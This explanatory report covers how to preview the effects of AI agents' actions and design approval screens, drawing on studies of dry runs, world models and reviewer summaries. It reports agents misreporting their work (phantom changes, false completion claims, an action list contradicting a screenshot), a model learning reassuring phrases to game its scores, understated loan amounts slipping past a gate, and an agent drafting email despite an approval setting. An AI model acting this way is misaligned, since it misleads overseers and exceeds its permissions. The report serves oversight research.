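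Reverse operations are less reliable than a rollback. To undo a call that sent three messages, the software has to delete those three and no others. GoEX can test a database reversal in a container, using a small imitation database that the language model also writes. A reversal might pass that test and still fail on the real database, which has other tables and rules. For calls to online services, GoEX records whether each new reversal worked so that it won't repeat a failure. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model to be wrong at most once, but even one failure could be unacceptable if the call made a large payment.

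A sent email can't be reliably undone, and running the action on a copy of the system won't show its effects, because the copy would have to include the recipient. If the preview tool blocks the network, the email program reports an error, and the reviewer sees neither the delivery nor its consequences. If the tool allows the connection, the email is sent. The reviewer can check the text, recipients and attachments beforehand, but these are part of the exact action, not its effects.

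Payments, phone notifications and requests to other companies' systems have the same problem. When GoEX can't reverse an action, it limits what the agent can do, for instance by letting it read email but not send any. Patil and colleagues also call on online services to offer dry runs designed for agents, which would show the user the resulting state before anything became final.

### Proving what a permission change allows

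Trying out a change to access permissions on a copy of the system often shows no immediate effect, because the change affects what people and programs will be able to do later. Nobody could test every possible future request, but software can sometimes prove whether the change would allow any request that is currently denied.

Suppose an access policy on AWS lets a program read and write files in a storage area called `invoices`. A user asks an agent to make sure the program can never delete an invoice, and the agent proposes this edit:

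```
  "Effect": "Allow",
- "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
+ "NotAction": ["s3:DeleteObject"],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::invoices/*"
```

In a statement that allows access, `NotAction` means "everything except", so the new line would let the program take every action on those files except those listed. The allowed actions would include `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`, which permanently deletes a stored version of a file. The line looks like a ban on deletion, but the old policy didn't allow deletion anyway.

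Let A(P) be the set of requests that policy P allows. The new access is

A(P_new) \ A(P_old),

meaning the requests that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer has a check, `CheckNoNewAccess`, that tests whether this set is empty. It translates both policies into logical formulas, and a solver looks for a request that belongs in the set. If the solver proves that no such request can exist, the edit passes. The edit above would fail.

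The method resembles equivalence checking for code, but access policies are much simpler than programs and have no loops, so Turing's result about programs that may never stop doesn't apply.

The proof covers only the two policies in the comparison. Any other policies that apply to the program also affect what it can do. The check flags only added permissions, so an edit that only removes permissions will pass, even if it cuts off a service that needs them.

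### Predicting effects with a language model

Many actions have no dry run, can't practically be tested on a copy, and don't follow rules simple enough to analyse. A language model can still predict their effects in writing from a description of the current state and the proposed action. *R-WoM* (2025) explains that this is useful for agents that operate a computer because many of their actions are irreversible or hard to undo, so the agents can't learn the consequences by trying everything.

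ToolEmu (2023) was an early version of this idea, built to help developers test agents rather than to show users a preview. It used GPT-4 to imitate the tools an agent would use, such as a bank account or a smart lock, so that developers could test risky tasks without real consequences. Human evaluators judged that 68.8% of the failures it found would also be failures in the real world.

Newer models predict specific results. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) tests how well models predict the next output of command lines, software tools, websites, phones and desktop computers. Another model grades each prediction against the real output. A model that Alibaba's Qwen team trained for the task had the highest average score, 58.7 out of 100. The best scores were about 70 for calls to software tools, 59 for the command line and 38 for web searches.

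The models did best on format and consistency and worst on factual accuracy, so a reviewer could see a prediction that looks like real output but contains the wrong file contents. During training, the Qwen model also learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to its predictions, because they raised its scores. The team had to change the training to discourage this. In an approval request, such a phrase would reassure a reviewer without giving any evidence that the action would succeed.

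Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Using World Model*, trained a model to predict how the screen would change after an action in Word, Excel or PowerPoint. The model first describes the change in words and then draws the new screen. Another model scored the descriptions from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.69, up from 0.60 before training. The researchers also tested whether an agent would choose the same next step after reading the description as after seeing the real screen. The choices matched 56% of the time with one agent model and 47% with another, although some of the mismatches may occur because agents can choose differently even when shown the same thing twice.

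### Changes the model doesn't know about

Business software can be especially hard to predict because one action may trigger rules the user never sees. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built with ServiceNow, which companies use to manage equipment, staff requests and technical problems. The test environment had more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows.

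In one example, an agent assigns a laptop or other equipment to an employee. The employee now has more than three items, so a workflow lowers their security clearance. A second workflow then takes away any equipment that requires the old clearance. The agent receives only a message that the assignment succeeded. In another case, one call caused 88 recorded changes in four tables.

The researchers asked three models to predict every database change after an action. They scored each prediction by its overlap with the real changes:

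overlap = |predicted ∩ actual| / |predicted ∪ actual|

If an action caused 88 changes and a model predicted 20 of them and nothing else, the overlap would be 20/88, or about 23%. The three models averaged an overlap of 18% to 22%, and predicted the complete list correctly only 5% to 9% of the time. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in particular predicted far too few changes. For example, they might predict that a new incident report would update the incident table, but miss the change to the table that stores performance statistics.

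All three models are much weaker than the current best, but a more capable model alone may not solve the problem. A company's workflows aren't in any training data, so a model that can't read them has to guess. When Gupta and colleagues gave models the record of actual database changes, GPT-5.1 identified 42% of the rule violations in a set of past actions, compared with 4% when it had only the tools' responses.

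Training a model on the observed effects of changes can help predict what a new change will break. In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) made changes to test systems, ran the services that depended on them and trained a small language model on which services broke. On new synthetic systems, the model had an F1 score of 0.571, compared with 0.431 for following known dependencies. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The dependency method was better at predicting effects through recorded connections, but the model found some connections missing from the records, so a preview could use both.

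The model can also estimate the probability β that a service will break. Su and colleagues use this to decide what to do before the change goes live. Let A be the cost of adapting the service in advance, D the cost of leaving it to break and K the cost of checking. Without a check, adapting is worthwhile if β > A/D. Checking first is better if

K + βA < min(A, βD).

Even an uncertain prediction of a change's effects can help a reviewer choose what to investigate. Suppose a change might break a service unless a developer adapts it. Adapting the service takes an hour, a breakdown would take up 20 hours, and checking whether the service needs adapting takes six minutes. If the predicted chance of a breakdown is 30%, checking first takes 24 minutes on average, compared with one hour for adapting the service without a check and six hours for doing nothing. If the chance is 97%, the developer should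 adapt the service without checking, because the check would rarely save any work.

Language models may also anticipate delayed harm that neither a dry run nor a copy would reveal. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes old logs. A copy would show the missing files, but not that auditors will later be unable to trace what happened. SafePred asks a model to predict the immediate result and the longer-term consequences, then compares them with a set of safety rules. The paper reports safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks. These scores measure how safely the agents behaved, not how accurate each prediction was.

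If SafePred predicts a violation, the agent has to propose something else, and it keeps trying until a proposal passes. These retries can let a harmful action through. Suppose each harmful proposal has an independent 5% chance of looking safe. If an agent makes ten such proposals, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, explains more generally that an agent that selects actions by their predicted outcomes will tend to favour those about which the predictor is too optimistic.

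### Between the preview and the execution

A preview may be based on the wrong state, as when Terraform listed a hundred new resources for DataTalks.Club. A language model's predictions also depend on the state it receives. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) tested whether models could judge the safety of commands to industrial machines. In each of 15 pairs of cases, the same command was safe in one machine state and unsafe in the other. Without the state, the two prompts in each pair were identical, and two of the models always gave the same answer to both. When the prompt included the state, three models could tell the cases apart, but a fourth still gave nearly the same answer to everything.

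Even a correct preview can go out of date while the reviewer reads it. What happens then depends on how the tool connects the preview to the execution:

| Preview | What happens if the state changes before execution |
|---|---|
| Terraform plan that the user didn't save | Terraform makes a new plan, which may contain different changes |
| Saved Terraform plan | Terraform carries out the approved changes, or refuses if its state file has changed |
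| Database transaction left open | Other users can't alter the rows it has changed until it ends |
| Database transaction rolled back and run again | The command may affect different rows |
| File changes recorded by `try` | `try` applies the recorded changes, possibly over someone's newer edits |
| Kubernetes dry run | The server processes the real request from the beginning, and the result may differ |
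| Language model's prediction | The action runs whether or not the prediction still holds |

A saved Terraform plan ties a reviewer's approval to the listed effects of a command as well as to the command itself. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* describes this as a guarantee that the changes Terraform applies match the ones a team approved, even if it applies them later or on a different machine. The guarantee covers only Terraform's actions, so the consequences of those actions can still change after approval. For example, if customers start using a server after a reviewer approves its deletion, deleting it will do more harm.

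When a tool can't save the approved changes, it can recheck the important assumptions just before it acts. *StateMirror* (2026) does this for coding agents. It identifies the conditions a proposed action depends on, such as a file existing or a program being available, and runs read-only checks on the live system. A harness could do the same for the supplier deletion by repeating the row counts and asking for a new approval if they had changed. A transaction could close the very short gap that remains between the check and the deletion.

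A check inside one system doesn't cover effects in another. A database can show every order line it would delete, but not that a nightly export will then remove the same orders from the accounting software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found that agents caused side effects in 5.5% to 25.9% of tasks, depending on the model. The rate was about 21% when the relevant information was spread across several tools, roughly twice the rate in simpler tasks. A preview from a single tool would therefore miss effects on other systems in tasks where side effects are especially common.

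## Do summaries of an agent's work help reviewers or only reassure them?

Few reviewers have time to read everything an agent has done, so most tools give them a summary. A clearer summary should make mistakes easier to find, but it might just make reviewers feel they have checked the work.

In February 2026, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published three studies of this problem using Magentic-UI, the Microsoft research prototype. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. In the first study, participants gave Magentic-UI three tasks to work on at once and checked the results. The standard display showed a trace, which lists the agent's plan, its description of each action, short summaries and screenshots.

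| Task | Attempts with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 |
| List a recipe site's tuna appetizers in a file | 5 of 10 |
| Compare annual passes with day tickets for a family visiting an aquarium | 10 of 12 |

The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors. Its results reflect the person and the agent together, so it can't show how many of the failures a better display would have prevented. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

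The one failed pizza order also included garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant read and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

That participant had a summary, but "summary" can mean three different things:

- The agent's own account is what the agent reports having done. Here it was the list of three items.
- A tool's record is a list of events captured by software other than the agent. A saved copy of the cart page would have shown two items.
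- A computed effect is a result that software works out from an action and the state of the system, such as what the customer would receive and pay if they placed the order now.

A study that finds fault with one of these may have no bearing on the others.

### Three summaries of finished tasks

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin's team made three new displays by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. The citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The specification display listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. For example, the agent assumed that a family buying a museum membership didn't want to bring guests.

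Participants saw finished tasks and judged whether each answer was correct. They could also say they had too little information, which the researchers counted as the correct response for some tasks.

| Display | Right verdict on wrong answers | Right verdict on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

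The flowchart drew attention to the agent's general approach, which often looked sensible even when the agent had carried out a step badly. One participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." The specification drew attention to what the answer needed. One participant ranked it first because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other two displays suggested unjustified confidence.

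The ranking is still uncertain. Each display had its own three tasks, so the flowchart's may have been harder. The percentages for wrong answers are also based on only 23 verdicts per display. Some participants found the specification confusing without an account of what the agent had done. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation display.

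### Faster, but no better at catching errors

The third study combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green check if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red X if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement took the participant to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each.

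Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (M_new − M_old) / s

M_new and M_old are the averages with each display, s is the standard deviation across both groups, and J is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. For example, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.64 with the ordinary trace and 4.82 with the new display. The difference of 1.18 is about 0.88 standard deviations, which J reduces to a g of 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative g means the average was lower with the new display.

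| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when participants missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers whether they saw the ordinary trace or the new display. The small gain in accuracy came from accepting more of the correct answers, two of which they had rejected with the ordinary trace.

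Participants' confidence also became a worse guide to whether they were right. With the ordinary trace, their confidence averaged 5.05 when they accepted a correct answer and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one. With the new display, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so they were about as confident in wrong answers as in correct ones. A reviewer who feels unsure may take a second look or ask a colleague, but the new display seems to have removed the extra doubt that participants felt about wrong answers.

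With only 12 participants, all of these estimates are rough, and the intervals for accuracy and speed include zero. Participants could also use the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have made their accuracy similar with both displays. People checking routine work would rarely put in that much effort.

The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed to the false confidence. They had added the marks by hand to match the agent's trace, so participants saw a green check mark even when the agent had wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. The third study therefore tested a better-organized version of the agent's own account. Check marks from a separate program that looked up the ticket price on the aquarium's website might have had a different effect.

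Explanations can also raise trust in an AI system that reviews code. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), engineers who saw only the system's recommendation to accept or reject a change gave it an average trust score of 3.41. The score was 3.77 when the system added its reasons and 3.99 when it also attached explanations to specific lines. These scores alone can't show whether the system deserved the extra trust.

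### How developers review agents' work

Outside experiments, reviewers choose what to check. In interviews with 17 developers, Dhanorkar and colleagues found four forms of oversight: setting limits and standing instructions before assigning a task, planning the work with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. The developers mostly described reviewing finished work. They rarely watched agents run, partly because they assigned small tasks that finished quickly.

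The developers found agents' code hard to review because they hadn't written it and there was so much of it. When they asked for a fix, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts too. To save time, many used the plan as a stand-in for the work and treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed the agent's explanations and change summaries for anything odd. One developer described glancing at a summary to see that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said," which checks whether the agent's account is consistent but not whether it is true.

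Developers also trusted agents more in areas they didn't know well, where they were least able to spot a mistake. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when the answers matched. One participant, however, read and approved every line.

A larger survey suggests that even people who review code carefully can approve actions casually. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They asked how often people approved seven kinds of action, including running destructive commands and reading passwords or other secrets, without close review.

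| Respondents | Often approved at least one kind of action without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code | 64 of 105 (61%) |
| Reviewed code less carefully | 65 of 97 (67%) |

The difference is small enough to be chance. Respondents were most likely to approve internet access and connections to outside services without close review (36% did so often) and least likely to do so for reading secrets (21%). Half of all respondents said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

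The survey suggests that a team can't assume people who review code carefully also check commands, many of which leave no trace in the code. But the survey relies on what people remember and are willing to admit. Approving an action quickly also isn't always a mistake, since many actions are familiar and harmless.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people review actions more closely. Of the respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who know the risks may prefer to watch the agent and interrupt it, but the researchers couldn't test this with their survey.

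People who inspected diffs were more careful about four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu's team suggests that a diff gives people something concrete to check. It may also be that people who are already cautious are more likely to inspect diffs. The team leaves open the question of whether approval requests that preview an action's effects lead to better decisions or only to more confidence.

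Of those surveyed, 41% often saw an agent report that it had finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. Yet only 20% said they logged or audited the agent's actions, which would let them check its reports against a record.

### Finding the decisions that need checking

A tool's record can contain facts that an agent's account leaves out, but it may be too long to read. Software could search the record for the few decisions a person should check. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (October 2026), Sun, Yan and colleagues tested how well language models do this. They built three sets of 100 software tasks, each set with a different kind of decision to find.

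SpecGAP took working programs with detailed requirements and deleted four or five from each document. The code still followed the deleted requirements, so the model had to notice behaviour that the document no longer called for. In one example, the missing text explained how to score unanswered questions, a choice that could reverse the ranking in a comparison of AI models.

SilentSwap leaves the requirements alone and changes the code. Each program contains five altered behaviours, but all the existing tests still pass. One alteration, for example, accepts answers with a similar meaning where the requirements call for an exact match. For each alteration, the researchers wrote a new test that passes on the original code and fails on the altered code, and they confirmed that the other four alterations didn't affect its result.

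FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions in which a user objected to one of the agent's decisions. The record stops just before the objection, and the model has to identify the decision. In one illustration, an agent cleaning up after a session deletes data that the user had asked it to keep.

Eight models tried each set twice, first using the original code or session record and then using an "evidence graph". To make the graph, ordinary software grouped related items, such as a user's request, the agent's action and the tool's response, and linked them to the source. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

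| Task | Original material | Evidence graph |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the deleted requirements (SpecGAP) | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| Explain the altered behaviour (SilentSwap) | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
| Identify the decision the user objected to (FeedbackTrace) | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |

The graph usually helped, but even the best model often failed to identify the decision a user would object to. All eight models found relevant evidence in more of the FeedbackTrace sessions with the graph than without it, but this didn't always help them understand what the decision meant.

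Sun and colleagues also tested three of the models on a set of examples, half of which contained nothing the user needed to know about. On the real sessions, GPT-5.6 Luna with the evidence graph raised an alarm in 94% of the cases that needed one and in 84% of those that didn't, so a reviewer would soon learn to ignore its alarms. GLM-5.3 raised false alarms in only 16% of cases but missed 46% of the decisions that mattered.

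Most failures happened when the model already had the evidence it needed. This was true of every failure the researchers examined in FeedbackTrace and roughly 70% to 80% in the other two sets. A more complete record wouldn't have fixed these mistakes. The models ran with reasoning switched off or set low, and none was among the strongest now available, so current models would probably do better.

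The benchmark measures what software can find for a reviewer, not whether the reviewer then makes a better decision. The researchers also added their method to Codex and ran five tasks with and without it. In one, Codex had to check that a program could connect to an outside service. Without the method, it reported that the check had passed, which was true, but the program had reused a saved response and never contacted the service. With the method, Codex found this in the record and told the user that the connection had not been tested.

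### Which summaries the evidence counts against

The strongest evidence is against relying on the agent's own account of its work. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin's team made that account clearer and easier to search, but participants missed just as many errors and were more confident. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 23,247 pull requests written by agents. The most common mismatch between description and code was a "phantom change", where the agent described work that wasn't in the diff. Reviewers can catch a phantom change by comparing the description with the diff, but a better-written description won't reveal it.

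There is less evidence on records, but it is more favourable. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about recorded agent runs, such as what the agent had produced and where its time had gone. They got 93% right with a new display and 80% with an existing dashboard. The questions tested whether people could find and understand facts, not whether they could judge if the agent had done the right thing. The consent-ledger experiment tested decisions, and participants approved fewer harmful requests when they could see a log of events and the user's restriction.

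Estes and colleagues propose using fixed rules to extract a short summary from the record of an agent's work. Each item would point to the step it came from, and the agent's reasoning would be labeled as the agent's explanation. The summary would also show whether a passing test belonged to the project or was a script the agent had written. They haven't yet tested this with reviewers. They plan to use the rate at which people approve incorrect changes as their main measure, because overall accuracy can hide such approvals. In the third Magentic-UI study, for example, accuracy rose slightly while the number of missed errors stayed the same.

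None of these findings count against showing reviewers effects computed by separate software. In *Self-Regression-Test*, Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied agents that rewrite their own "skills", which are reusable instructions and code. An edit that helps with a new task may break an old one, so their software turns records of earlier runs into tests and runs these on the proposed version. Eighteen people judged updates from the diff alone, the diff with the raw records, or the diff with the test results. With the test results, they approved fewer bad updates and rejected fewer good ones. The gap between their confidence and their accuracy also fell from 19 points to 8.

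The test results come from running the new version, so they can contradict what the agent says, but they cover only some of what a skill does. Yi and colleagues estimate that their tests covered 71% to 89% of the older tasks, depending on how the software kept the tests up to date. Tests of the final answer can also miss a change. Yi and colleagues give an example in which an edit improves how a skill ranks search results but drops the step that removes duplicates. The answers stay the same until a search returns duplicates, so the software also has to test whether the skill still performs that step.

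Computed effects can also falsely reassure reviewers if they come from the same reasoning as the proposal, as they did in Tatasciore's experiment. A reviewer who sees "12 rows will be deleted" therefore needs to know whether that number came from a database query or the agent's estimate.

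## How to build a review screen that shows side effects

Each layer reveals some problems and hides others, as the table shows. "Revealed" means a reviewer who knows the task can see the problem by reading that layer. "With effort" means the layer contains evidence of the problem, but the reviewer has to look something up or connect several facts. "Hidden" means the layer would normally look the same without the problem. The observed effects come from earlier steps or from a trial run on a copy.

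| Problem | Plan | Exact action | Predicted effects | Observed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the goal | Revealed | With effort | With effort | With effort |
| An argument is wrong | Hidden | With effort | Revealed | Revealed |
| Unedited code behaves differently | Hidden | With effort | With effort | With effort |
| The action deletes live data | Hidden | Hidden | Revealed | Revealed |
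| Several steps together send data the user restricted | Hidden | Hidden | With effort | With effort |
| The effect is outside the tool's view | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

A wrong account number appears in the exact action, but few reviewers know the right number by heart. A preview that looks up the account can show the name of the person who would get the money. The exact action also doesn't show whether live data will be deleted, because `terraform destroy` is the same text whether it removes duplicates or a production database.

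The plan doesn't show the reviewer when an edit changes the behaviour of unedited code, and finding such a change at any other layer takes effort. With a diff, the reviewer has to find the code that depends on the edit. Impact analysis can list that code among many false alarms, and a test run reveals the change only if someone tries the right input. For the restricted data, the reviewer has to connect the preview with the file's history and the user's restriction.

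*Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared 111 approvals with what the approved commands then did, using six broad kinds of effect, such as file changes and network access. The approval record alone left out at least one kind of effect in 40 of them. Adding general knowledge of what each command does reduced that to 17, and adding the project's own configuration files reduced it to 13. A good prediction can therefore prevent most of these omissions, but the screen also has to show what the software couldn't check.

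### What existing permission systems offer

Research on agent permissions has mostly dealt with how users set limits and how software enforces them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 systems that let individual users decide what an agent may do. Twelve try to reduce the work of setting permissions, for example by accepting rules in plain language or predicting them from the request. Eleven express the rules in a precise formal language, and twelve enforce them without relying on a language model's judgment, but none of the 21 fully achieves all three.

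Only six of the systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Some of the others treat one approval as a lasting preference, but a user who lets an agent email a colleague today may not want it to do so next month.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The agents tended either to interrupt users often or to let a model approve actions with little explanation. For example, the researchers set a tool to "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, but Claude still created an email draft without requesting approval. Claude later wrote that it had inferred permission from their request. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser.

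A better display of effects can't help when software approves an action without showing the request to a reviewer. In those cases, the software should record which rule or model allowed the action and let the user withdraw that permission.

### What to show first

The user's original instruction belongs at the top of the screen, word for word. Reviewers need to know what the task called for to tell whether an effect is a side effect, and they may have forgotten the exact wording after an hour of other work. Showing the instruction is the first of four design principles in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*.

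The predicted effects come next, with the worst first. One way to combine severity and reversibility is to rank each effect by

loss = min(H, U),

where H is the harm if the effect stands and U is the cost of undoing it, including any harm done in the meantime. If an effect can't be undone, the loss is H. Deleting 500 gigabytes of temporary files that a program can rebuild in ten minutes would rank below deleting 40 handwritten customer notes that have no backup. A list sorted by size would put them the other way round.

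*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also treats reversibility as the most important of its criteria for automating actions, because it "converts an error into a cost."

Software can't calculate H from the command alone, so a team has to decide beforehand which databases, accounts and recipients matter most. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) likewise argues that a policy tied to specific tools should determine what counts as high impact, so that the model doesn't have to guess from the wording of a request. For people who don't write software, the screen could list the effects under the everyday headings used in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, such as spending, sending, deleting and accessing private information.

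The third part of the screen lists what the software couldn't determine. Each item should be specific enough for the reviewer to act on. For example, a reviewer can follow up on "could not check whether another account holds a backup", but not on "some effects may be unknown", which is true of almost any action.

The exact action and the supporting evidence come last, because most reviewers will need them only to check something higher on the screen. The screen can show the command in full, or link to it if it is long. Each effect should link to the query result or recorded event it came from.

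### Why the agent shouldn't write the effects

An agent's description of its actions often differs from what it does. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise three commercial agents and found that this mismatch was the most common error. In one travel task, the agent's list of actions included a click on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th selected. A reviewer who read only the list would have approved the wrong date.

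Software that checks an agent's description has the same weakness. *Janus* (2026) tested a gate that compared a model's requests to pay loans with the model's approval limit. The gate refused every request that the model declared to be over the limit, but it paid seven that the model had understated.

The numbers on the screen should come from database queries, preview tools and the harness's log. A language model can turn those records into readable sentences, as long as each sentence links to its source. If only a model can predict an effect, the screen should label that effect as a prediction. The screen can also show the agent's reasons, under a separate label, because they may reveal a misunderstanding.

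### A screen for a destructive command

The following mock-up is for a fictional case based on the DataTalks.Club deletion. A user has asked an agent to remove nine duplicate resources, but an old state file now points Terraform at the live course website.

| Part of the screen | What the reviewer reads | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Your instruction | "Delete the duplicates you created tonight. Don't touch production." | The user's message, copied by the harness |
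| Overall effect | Deletes 5 resources. The agent created none of them tonight. The 9 resources it did create will remain. | Terraform's deletion preview, compared with the harness's log |
| Can't be undone | Deletes the database `courses-prod`, which has 2.1 million rows and last changed 3 minutes ago. Its 7 automatic snapshots will go too. No other backup found in this account. | Terraform's preview, read-only queries and a stored rule about snapshots |
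| Can be rebuilt | Deletes a private network, a server cluster and 2 load balancers. The course website will be offline until someone rebuilds them. | Terraform's preview and the website's configuration |
| Not determined | Whether another account holds a backup. Which outside services use the database. | Checks that the preview tool couldn't complete |
| Exact action | `terraform destroy` in the folder `infra`, with a state file unpacked from `old-laptop.zip` at 22:41. Links to the full preview and tonight's commands. | The harness's record of commands and file changes |
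| Agent's explanation, not checked | Terraform created the duplicates, so removing them through Terraform is simpler. | The agent |

The second row is probably the most useful, and the harness can fill it in without interpreting the user's instruction. For any deletion, it can compare the list of items to be deleted with its record of what the agent created during the session. A user who wanted to remove tonight's duplicates would see that the command removes everything except them.

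Terraform's preview alone wouldn't be enough for this screen, because it would list the database but not the automatic snapshots. Someone has to add a rule about the snapshots to the preview tool.

The approval button could read "Delete these 5 resources and 7 snapshots" instead of "Yes". When the reviewer clicks it, the harness would run the saved Terraform plan. The screen should not show green check marks, because in the Magentic-UI study they may have added to reviewers' false confidence.

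For an action this serious, the harness could also ask the reviewer how many resources they expect to delete before showing the list. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this a pre-commitment mechanism, meant to stop people from adjusting their expectations to match what the agent proposes. Such an expectation alerted Grigorev to the first Terraform list. But the paper also cites early evidence that users tend to dislike systems that reduce overreliance, and asking this question before every file edit would soon become a nuisance.

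### Different tasks need different displays

A list of deleted resources suits an infrastructure command but is a poor way to review a new web page. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that what a reviewer sees should depend on the task and the user. They suggest showing a web page as an image, so the reviewer can judge the design at a glance. For a program that processes data, they suggest a short summary of the main steps, including how it handles missing values.

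Wang and colleagues would have the coding system choose what to show. That could work for a design review, but an agent that misunderstood the task might also choose evidence that hides the misunderstanding. For consequential actions, having the harness choose by fixed rules would be safer. For example, it would always show row counts with a database command and a list of what is newly allowed with a change to access permissions.

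Reviewers may need a map when an edit affects several parts of a program. *Vibe-GUIDE*, a prototype by Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (September 2026), shows a program as a graph of up to about eight modules. Each module represents something the software does, such as tracking a budget, and labelled arrows show how the modules work together. A module blinks while the agent works on its files and stays highlighted after a change. A language model separate from the coding agent draws the graph and updates it after each edit.

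The researchers randomly assigned 16 developers to use the coding agent with the graph or with only a chat panel. Everyone had three 15-minute tasks, each building on the last, in a copy of a Python program that converts text into web pages. They then answered questions about the code while they could still look at it.

The table gives the median for each group. Cliff's delta is the chance that a randomly chosen graph user scored higher than a randomly chosen chat user, minus the chance that the graph user scored lower. It ranges from −1 to 1.

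| Measure | Graph | Chat only | Cliff's delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they had built (16 points) | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.03 | −0.49 to 0.53 |
| Relationships between components (18 points) | 7.5 | 4.0 | 0.45 | −0.15 to 0.81 |
| Exact locations in the code (5 points) | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.45 | −0.80 to 0.12 |
| Extra minutes on later tasks compared with the first | 0.4 | 4.5 | −0.80 | −0.95 to −0.37 |

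The main comprehension score was nearly the same in both groups. Graph users seemed to understand relationships better and locations worse, but the intervals for both differences include zero. The clearest difference was that chat users slowed down on the later tasks and graph users didn't. Chou and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

Graph users also trusted the agent slightly less, with a median of 17 out of 20 compared with 18. They used the graph mainly to look around, and sent 43 of their 47 requests to the agent through the chat panel. Nineteen updates named affected modules, but users looked at or searched for one of those modules before their next request only 9 times. Participants still asked for diffs and independent tests, and all eight graph users admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them.

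The study didn't measure whether the graph helps people catch bad edits. Every attempt passed the tests that came with the tasks, and developers could paste the task into the agent. The graph shows where an edit belongs and what it connects to, but not whether the connected code now behaves differently. It would work best on a review screen as a link beside an effect such as "checkout totals changed", for a reviewer who wants to know how the discount function is connected to the checkout.

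### When to ask

Even a good screen will lose readers if it appears too often. Asking is worthwhile if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of the interruption:

h × k × L > c.

Here, h is the chance that the action is harmful, k is the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch, L is the loss that remains after any undoing, and c is the cost of the request.

Suppose a review takes half a minute and catches three-quarters of harmful actions. If losing a database would mean 1,000 hours of work, asking for approval saves time on average when the chance of that loss is above about 1 in 90,000. If undoing a bad file edit takes one minute, asking saves time only when the chance of a bad edit is above two in three. This calculation understates the drawbacks of asking, because people wrongly refuse some good actions and every extra request makes them less likely to read the next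 one. But the two thresholds are so far apart that rough estimates are enough.

Teams rarely know h, so a practical rule can use reversibility, predictability and stakes:

| Can software undo every effect? | Are the effects known? | Worst plausible loss | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Any | Runs the action and keeps it for later review |
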